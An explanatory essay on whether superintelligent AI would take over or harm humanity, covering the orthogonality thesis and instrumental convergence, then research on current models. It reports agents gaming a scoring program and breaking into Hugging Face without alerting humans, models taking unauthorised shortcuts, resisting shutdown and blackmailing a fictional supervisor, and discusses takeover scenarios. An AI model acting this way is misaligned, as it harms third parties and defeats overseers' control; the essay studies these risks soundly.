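If any of these reasons worked, some people would live, but they might have little control over their future. Matolcsi asks only that the AI leave people free on one planet for at least a billion years, while it keeps the rest of the universe. He would still give two planets in exchange for a much worse outcome, in which the AI killed most people and let some of the others live in freedom.

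Thompson accepts that the patient dictator could enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education as long as this made them produce more. That is better than death, but this motive would give the AI no reason to look after people who were too old or ill to work.

Greenblatt counts some kinds of survival as death, such as having an AI rewire your brain without your consent so that you approve of it. But people who lived out their natural lives in a shelter while the AI boiled the oceans outside would count as survivors. So his estimate that about half of us would survive an AI takeover doesn't mean there is an even chance of a future that most people would want. He says the future would probably be much worse even if nobody died.

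Some of the disagreement between Soares and his critics comes from this difference. Soares cares a great deal about what humanity could do with the galaxies it might reach, so he regards losing them as a catastrophe even if the AI leaves us the Earth. One critic replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that someone who mainly fears the loss of distant galaxies should not tell them they will almost certainly die.

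Even people who cared only about the Earth would not fully control it. Matolcsi wants the AI to step in when humans are about to destroy themselves with some new technology, but otherwise to interfere as little as possible. The AI would decide which technologies were that dangerous, and people who disagreed could not overrule it.

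## Would greater intelligence bring better values?

We wouldn't need to reward or threaten an AI that controlled the world to stop it from killing us if it understood that killing us was wrong and acted on that understanding. It could probably understand this, since a superintelligence would presumably be better than us at moral philosophy. Whether it would care is a harder question, which philosophers have long debated about humans.

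### Knowing and wanting

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A doctor and a poisoner may agree about everything arsenic does to the body and still act differently, because the doctor wants to protect her patients and the poisoner wants to kill. Learning more chemistry would only make each of them better at what they were already trying to do. Hume's view applies to moral knowledge too. The poisoner may believe that murder is wrong, but this will stop him only if he also wants to avoid doing wrong.

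If Hume was right, greater intelligence gives an AI truer beliefs and better plans without settling what it wants. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass us in moral thinking, but held that its original motivations would be up to its designers. He later added that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else might override them.

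The weak form of the thesis is that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible. The strong form adds that intelligence gives an agent no tendency towards any particular goal. Suppose developers trained many AIs in the same way, and half of the ordinary ones turned out kind, but 99% of the superintelligent ones did. The unkind 1% would be enough to make the weak form true, but the strong form would be false.

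The Effective Altruism Forum article *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the weak form of the thesis and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments justify. For example, Bostrom's comparison with an evolved alien is a good reason to think a superintelligence could lack human motives, but it doesn't show how often one would.

### Moral truths that motivate

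Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, thought that reason required morality, so a more rational being would see more clearly what was right and be more strongly moved to do it. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests in *The Singularity* that if Kant was right, we would have less control over a superintelligence's values, but those values would be better.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has put together a more exact argument of this kind, which the philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out and then rejects:

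1. There are objective moral truths. (This view is called moral realism.)
2. We can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. (This is called moral internalism.)
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

Both premises have substantial support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically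 normal or practically rational, or that other desires can outweigh the motivation. An AI might not be normal in that sense, and its desire for paperclips might outweigh any moral motivation it had.

Dung thinks the argument fails even if the strong version of internalism is true. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give excellent advice, but feel no motivation to do what she calls right. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, while denying that she genuinely judges anything to be right. Perhaps she uses the word to mean "what other people call right". Similarly, a superintelligence could tell us that killing is wrong and then turn us all into paperclips. Internalists would conclude that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement, but it would be just as dangerous.

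An internalist could reply that this AI lacks some moral knowledge and so isn't fully superintelligent. But it would be just as good at designing weapons, and just as dangerous to us, whatever we called it.

### A mind that questions its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection. They don't claim that moral truths would compel a superintelligence to be good, only that it would be able to think about its goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument for the danger of AI like this:

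1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence like that of humans, but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. For example, "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark" fails because "light" refers first to weight and then to colour.

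Müller and Cannon then take both premises to be about general intelligence, and think this makes the second one false. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and sometimes change them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realise that there are better things to do. It would be strange if a mind far beyond ours in every respect couldn't do the same.

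If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes harder to defend. Programs already play Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A Go program would become dangerous only if it could reason about things outside the game, such as power stations and bribes. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning would stop there. They imagine a vastly improved program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". The usual argument requires that this program never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they find it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

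However, the two thoughts are easy to distinguish, because being switched off affects the program's chances of winning and the relative importance of Go doesn't. The program could also have both thoughts and act on only one. A good planner has to know that stabbing people hurts them, if only to predict that they will run away, but it needn't treat their pain as a reason not to stab them.

Dung replies that an AI may be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. Müller and Cannon considered the possibility that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation. They thought that anyone relying on this possibility would have to defend it, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Dung thinks the thesis has always meant that an AI could have the insight without the motivation, since it concerns final goals and not moral understanding. Either way, the argument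 that AI is dangerous requires only an AI that is capable enough to overpower people and doesn't care about them. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history, who clearly had general intelligence, threatened large parts of humanity without any self-examination that transformed them.

### Why give up a goal you want to achieve?

Like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI that wants paperclips has a reason to keep its current goal, because it would judge any change by that goal. It might even avoid reading moral philosophy if it suspected this would change its goal.

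But people do seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests two explanations. Our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Or AIs may differ from us because the process that gives them their goals is separate from their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become excellent at getting it. Some systems trained on video games learned to go round in circles indefinitely, collecting points instead of playing properly, and they kept doing this as they got better at the game.

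The evidence from games is suggestive, but a reward isn't necessarily a goal, as Turner came to stress, and playing a video game requires very little understanding of people. Dung leaves open whether developers could train an AI to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks using any reward they chose. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suspects they couldn't. He thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, and points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, removing an AI's moral sense might damage the rest of its intelligence, which would refute the strong form of orthogonality but not the weak form.

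The goal-preservation argument also assumes that the AI has a settled goal to preserve. An AI with hundreds of conflicting desires would have to decide between them, as people do, and might end up with goals it didn't start with. It could lose good values this way as well as bad ones. For example, an AI with a strong interest in computer chips and a slight concern for people might make itself more consistent by giving up its concern for people.

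### Learning what a paperclip is

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an AI with a complicated goal would have to work out what that goal was, and that this might lead it to ethics. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or normal paperclips that nobody can use because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. Designers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn the answers.

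Petersen describes a difficulty here that he calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI has a reason to change its final goal, that reason must come from some deeper goal, which was the real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Yet Ebenezer Scrooge seems to learn that warmth matters more than money. Petersen proposes that we can improve our goals by making them fit with one another and with our beliefs, without treating any of them as beyond revision.

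Some strange goals fail this test. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a similar person, Hortense, who books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plan against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a good planner would have trouble keeping such a preference. But a goal can be consistent and still be terrible, and he accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula might seek to maximise suffering.

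Petersen therefore needs a further step to get from consistency to kindness. Software is easy to copy and divide, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a descendant that carries on its work. The AI will want both to share its goals. Petersen argues that it will also look back and see itself as carrying on its designers' work. It can guess why they wanted paperclips, so it will make useful ones. The designers were themselves carrying on other people's projects, and the AI will find no clear place to stop until it is weighing everyone's goals together. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

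The AI seems more likely to study its designers' goals than to adopt them. We know that evolution gave us sexual desire because it led to children, yet many of us use contraception without feeling that we have misunderstood our own desires. An AI could likewise treat its designers' intentions as evidence of what "paperclip" meant and ignore everything else they cared about. Petersen's argument works better for an AI that already wants to do what its designers had in mind, but somebody would have to give it that desire.

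He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument needs several claims to all be true. Six independent claims, each 82 per cent likely, would have about the same chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, the AI would have nothing to learn, and he agrees that we would be in serious trouble.

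### Clever people, kind and cruel

Some clever people are kind and others are cruel, so one might try to judge whether intelligence improves values by counting how many there are of each. In a summary of his article, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.

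One brilliant and cruel person is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness in humans. To show that intelligence tends to make people kinder, we would need to know that the scientists opposed the Nazis because they were clever. Many of them were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, which gave them other reasons. Even if intelligence does tend to make people kinder, the same might not be true of AI. People share the same social instincts and mostly grow up in families, whatever their intelligence, so being clever may help them act on a concern for others that they already have. Intelligence could not have that effect in an AI without that concern.

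Clever people may also be kind because it benefits them, but an AI with the same motive would be kind to us only as long as it benefited. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider this motive and two other ways that intelligence might improve an AI's behaviour: by giving it a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or by leading it to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge that all three are either not enough or unlikely to happen unless designers deliberately bring them about.

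### What a moral AI might do with us

Suppose Kant was right, and the AI discovers the moral truth and acts on it. We might not like the result. If the truth is that we should create as much happiness as possible, human beings may be an inefficient way to do it. If a computer could support an equally happy mind on one watt, the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies need could support 800 billion digital minds instead.

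Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that humanity's extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this view and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. In that case, they say, we probably shouldn't call it a risk. Dung thinks we probably ought not to resist. Many people would resist anyway, and they would have some excuse, since they couldn't tell an AI that had discovered the moral truth from one that was mistaken or lying.

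A moral truth might also protect us. If people have a right to life that no amount of happiness can outweigh, an AI that does what is right would leave us alone. So hoping that intelligence will bring better values means hoping both that the AI will do what is right and that what is right includes keeping us alive.

### Do bad values make an AI dangerous?

An AI may not threaten us even if intelligence doesn't improve its values. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could have any goal at all, but denies that it would therefore have a reason to seek extreme amounts of resources. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals, as opening an umbrella promotes staying dry. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would have reason to seek such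 resources therefore depends on what it means to promote a goal.

The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we have to ask what it is more likely than. Sharadin shows that the usual answers give absurd results. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only by doing nothing further. Doing nothing clearly promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to compare one action with another:

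doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if P(G, given X) > P(G, given Y)

For almost any goal, seeking extreme resources rather than none passes this test, but an AI will rarely face that choice. Sharadin rejects the alarming claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek extreme resources rather than moderate ones. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, he is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

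Another theory is that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. If an AI wants to count every grain of sand, counting another grain does this, but buying a power station doesn't. This theory seems too strict, because buying a train ticket surely promotes your goal of visiting your grandmother, even though it doesn't bring you any closer to her. Sharadin notes that supporters of the theory usually combine it with one about probability, which brings us back to his comparison.

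The comparison is useful because it makes us name the alternative, but the gum example may be too easy. A maximiser with nothing else to do, like the one that kept recounting its hundred paperclips, could use a million dollars to guard against the shop closing early. For the AI that calculates pi, extreme resources are better than moderate ones. Sharadin answers, like Gallow, that having extreme resources is better but pursuing them may not be. This answer is less convincing the more capable the AI is. His stronger point is that nobody has shown such open-ended goals to be typical of superintelligences. Whether an AI is dangerous then depends on which goals it gets.

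### Building the values in

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doesn't expect good values to come with intelligence. At a conference in August 2025, he proposed that developers give AIs something like maternal instincts. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. The mother can't ignore the baby's crying, and she wants the baby to do well. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into a machine.

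A mother's love for her baby doesn't come from being cleverer than it, so Hinton's comparison fits Hume's view better than Kant's. The comparison is also awkward because mothers often overrule their babies, and most care far more about their own children than about anyone else's. An AI would have to care this much about eight billion people who weren't its children, and still let them run their own lives. Language models may pick up some human care from the text they learn from, but Hinton wants an instinct strong enough to last when the AI no longer needs us.

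If developers managed to build an AI that cared about us as a mother cares about her children, the goal-preservation argument would work in our favour. Few mothers would take a pill that stopped them loving their children, even if it gave them more free time. The AI would have the same reason to protect its concern for us as the paperclip AI has to protect its interest in paperclips. But it would protect a slightly wrong version of that concern just as firmly, so developers would have to find their mistakes while they could still correct them.

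## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

Researchers have no superintelligence to study, but since 2025 they have tested many language models for the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. These models can write software, use computers and work on their own for days. Some models have blackmailed a fictional supervisor, and some have attacked a real company. In other tests, models behaved well more than nine times in ten.

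A model can appear to seek power for reasons that have little to do with wanting it. It may have misunderstood an unclear instruction, or be acting out the kind of story it thinks the user has in mind. It may also have noticed that it is being tested, and behave better or worse as a result. Findings about current models also may not carry over to far more capable systems, whatever explains them. Byrnes thinks present language models are a poor guide to superintelligence because he expects a superintelligence to work differently.

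### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders, Greenblatt and two staff members of METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems), examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also published its own report, whose claims the three did not check.

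OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, in which each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

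Only a small share of all the agents took part, mainly because few of them found the others. Of the 533 agents that were exchanging messages as the attack accelerated, over 90 per cent joined in.

Most of the agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for help had usually been given one of these tasks. They were trying to trick the scoring program, and thought Hugging Face might have information about it. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one reason per agent.

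| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents already had answers that would have passed. They believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached those answers, but it didn't.

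### Power or persistence?

The 66 agents with a general interest in computers and login details are the best evidence here for instrumental convergence, because computers and login details help with almost any task. The investigators found that agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful.

But the agents showed little sign of valuing power for its own sake. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

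Many agents also put the group's success before their own survival. They ran experiments that could end their own run or make them fail their task, because the results would be useful to others. This fits Bostrom's remark that software may care more about its goal than about any one copy of itself. An optimiser that cared only about its own score would have used the others' discoveries and spent all its time on its own task, but the investigators saw little of this behaviour. One researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their generosity.

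The agents were much less considerate towards Hugging Face. Many wrote that the attack went beyond their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part. Another objected to a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

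Narrow persistence at a task therefore describes the incident better than a wish for power does. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the problem might be simpler, and that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This is probably right, but Omohundro gave the same kind of explanation for why his chess robot would rob a bank, with money only a means to playing chess.

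The agents did lack the open-ended goal that would make such a robot permanently dangerous. Most of them would have met their goal once they got a pass, as the milk robot does once it makes its delivery. The incident shows that agents may seize things that belong to others while pursuing a limited goal, but not that they would keep doing so after reaching it.

Role-play and awareness of being tested can explain only part of this behaviour. The test was about hacking, so the agents already had it in mind, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict the use of GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking. Agents doing someone's accounts might have behaved better. The agents in this test knew they were being tested and wanted to cheat, but many also recognised that Hugging Face was not part of the test.

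The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about their actions. It comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not be what caused their behaviour. The investigators did not have time to check the AI model's classification carefully, and they did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

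### When the honest route is blocked

If impossible tasks helped to cause the attack, blocking the proper way to do a job should make models misbehave in ordinary work too. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Instrumental Choices*, a few months before the attack. They gave ten models seven jobs of the kind a company might give an AI assistant. In one, the model had to submit a computing job before a deadline. It could request priority through its assigned account or use a more privileged account that it had not been assigned. In another, a machine was about to shut down before the model had finished its analyses. The model could ask for more time or tamper with the controls.

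Each job came in eight versions, and every model did each version three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts. The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or about 5 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86, and three of the seven jobs accounted for 73.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate of cheating by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in the 210 attempts at that version. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. So the models cheated more when they could not otherwise finish, rather than simply becoming more ruthless as the stakes rose.

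*SysAdmin* (2026) reports an even lower rate, with power-seeking in 1.82 per cent of 2,800 tasks. The researchers easily detected power-seeking when they told the models to pursue power, so the low rate isn't merely a failure to detect it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose realistic, low-stakes jobs and avoided hints, so that the models would be less likely to play a part or suspect a test. Their results are therefore a better guide to everyday behaviour than those of most of the more dramatic experiments. But an average over ordinary jobs can hide rare situations in which nearly every agent misbehaves. If one job in a thousand led 90 per cent of agents to break the rules and the others never did, the overall rate would be 0.09 per cent, and a test with 1,680 attempts might easily miss the problem.

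A low rate is also weak evidence about how a much more capable system would behave. Using a better account without permission is far less serious than disempowering humanity, so these tests don't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They can't rule it out either, because none of the models had the opportunity to disempower anyone on that scale.

### Do models resist being switched off?

Some experiments test self-preservation more directly. In the best-known one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched it off. They counted it as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems.

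*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests of whether AI models resist shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this very surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and nothing indicated that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

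The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Even with these instructions, a model might agree to be switched off without realising that it had to ask for the next problem to make this happen. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained this to three leading models, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said they were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. If the models had been trying to save themselves, hearing this should have made them resist more.

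So most of the original effect looks like confusion about which instruction mattered more. Thorstad also points out that there was only one task, that it involved no serious harm, and that most of the remaining resistance to shutdown came from a single model out of 13. He thinks the results are far from showing that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

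Clear instructions stop a system from resisting shutdown only if it gives them enough weight. Grok 4 still resisted two-thirds of the time after researchers told it that shutdown mattered more than its task. This is hard to explain as confusion about priorities, although the model may not have known how to comply. A more capable system would probably understand the instruction perfectly, but whether it obeyed would depend on its goals.

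In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's report *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints in part, says that models from every major provider Anthropic tested took harmful actions of this kind in at least some cases. Some leaked company secrets, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a death.

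Anthropic attributed this behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than error. The reasoning may well have been strategic, but the scenario also resembles a thriller. It has a secret, a deadline and a villainous way out, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers could predict what happens next. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that changing whether the models thought they were in a test also changed their behaviour. That makes it harder to know what they would do in a real office.

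In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in real use. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents will knowingly harm a real company during a test, though those agents were not trying to save themselves. That makes the blackmail experiment harder to dismiss as play-acting, but it does not show that models have a stable desire to survive.

### Does reinforcement learning make models seek power?

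Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to make AIs more ruthless, and companies are using more and more of it. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) presents a test for this called InstrumentalEval, with 76 scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking computers and pretending to be aligned. A second AI model classifies each answer by whether it expresses instrumental reasoning of that kind.

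Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied the test to one model at 16 points in its training. The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released versions from many stages. They first trained it to imitate good answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. These are some of the results:

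| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating good answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate had already risen before reinforcement learning began. It peaked early in that stage and then fell to less than half of where it started. A researcher who compared only the model before reinforcement learning with the model at step 200 would have concluded that reinforcement learning made it more dangerous. Early results from a larger model in the same family also show a fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though they cover only the beginning and the end.

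The fall is better established than the peak. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second AI model judge the same answers, it agreed with the first 88 per cent of the time on the final version but only 55 per cent at step 200, close to the 50 per cent expected from two judges tossing coins. The researchers also cut off each answer at a fixed length, so if the model thought for longer in later versions, the judges may have seen less of what it would eventually have said.

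They checked whether threatening or harmful wording in the scenarios explained the pattern. Several features of the wording together accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and removing the effect of harmful wording left the overall fall unchanged. But the type of scenario matters a great deal. In an independent version of *InstrumentalEval*, GPT-4o gave instrumental answers to 95 per cent of the scenarios about evading shutdown and to none of those about deception. In the scenarios about pretending to be aligned, its rate was 36 per cent in this version and 64 per cent with the original program. Each category has so few scenarios that a handful of different verdicts can change the result a lot.

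The test measures what a model writes in reply to a scenario, which may differ from what the model would do. A model that reasons openly about avoiding shutdown may never do it, and one that has learned to write harmless answers might behave badly when it has real tools.

Reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat when cheating works. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes, such as a way to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. Learning to solve maths problems honestly gives a model no practice in this, so OLMo-3 could become less inclined to scheme while a model trained on a badly designed game became more inclined to.

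That counts against the claim that more reinforcement learning always makes an AI more power-seeking. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, because he expects trouble from systems that rely on reinforcement learning much more heavily than today's language models do, and neither experiment tested such a system.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

A system that seeks power for the sake of some final goal must prefer some outcomes to others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences of this kind. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the outcomes,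 because a model might favour whichever came first.

They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

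where Φ turns the result into a probability by using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better and had fewer circular preferences like those of Gustafsson's professor. Comparing three outcomes in pairs takes three questions, which can be answered in eight ways. Two of the eight are circular, so a model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of cases. In the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in AIs as they get larger. Some of the values were disturbing, and in some cases they report, a model valued itself above humans.

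Defenders of the coherence argument would expect this, but it shows less than it may seem to. A model forced to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album has to pick one even if it prefers neither. If it picked each half the time, it might be indifferent or have one of Thornley's preferential gaps, and the researchers would have to add a dollar to one option to find out which.

Consistent answers also don't prove that a model will act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models, using choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, so the newer models were consistent too. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

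Other researchers have therefore studied what models choose to do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models decisions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from their choices. These inferred preferences described later actions considerably better than the models' stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between real tasks, cites work in which models' choices were only moderately consistent with one another. It also cites work in which different models stated almost identical values but often acted against them.

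Even stated judgements may be inconsistent when the questions ask for numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a particular person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers well. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But a model can rank outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another, which an agent needs to know to weigh risks.

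*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model and the subject, and should not count as evidence of a stable utility function. That seems fair for present models. The trend in stated preferences could still matter for future models if developers build agents that act on those preferences. Even then, an agent with consistent preferences could prefer to leave humans alone.

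### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

If models don't reliably act on their preferences, they might do harm mainly by accident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how often a model's failures resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal and how often they are simply erratic. They borrowed a method from statistics that divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

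Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one. Variance is how much the results scatter around their own average.

Three delivery robots should all bring parcels to house number 100. One always goes to number 104. Its bias is 4, or 16 when squared, and its variance is zero, so its error is 16. Another goes to 96 half the time and 104 the other half. Its average is right, but its variance is 16, so its error is also 16. A third goes to 100 half the time and 108 the other half. Its average is 104, so its squared bias and its variance are both 16, and its error is 32.

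The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 for the robot that always makes the same mistake, 1 for the one that is right on average, and 1/2 for the third. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers divided the error similarly, using the probabilities that a model gave each answer.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance between attempts. Longer attempts were more erratic than shorter attempts at the same question, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

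Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones were somewhat more erratic, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

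Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This is evidence against treating every failure as a sign of a hidden plan. But the measure has limits that matter for the argument about superintelligence.

Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, so variance makes up 25 per cent of its error. If a larger model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6, variance makes up 60 per cent of its error. The larger model counts as more incoherent, although its results vary less than the small model's.

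The measure also concerns results rather than aims, and an agent can get erratic results while pursuing the same goal throughout. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often misunderstood their situation, and many of the things they tried failed, but they spent days trying to get a pass mark. Someone who recorded only which attempts worked might call the agents incoherent and miss that the attempts had the same aim.

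Those agents could also correct one another, so a group of erratic agents may be steadier than any of its members. The researchers found that averaging several answers from o4-mini divided its variance by the number of answers, so 32 answers would reduce a variance of 16 to 0.5. They doubt that this helps much with actions in the world, which often can't be undone. But during the attack on Hugging Face, agents repeated one another's experiments and refuted mistaken theories. The investigators thought that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have.

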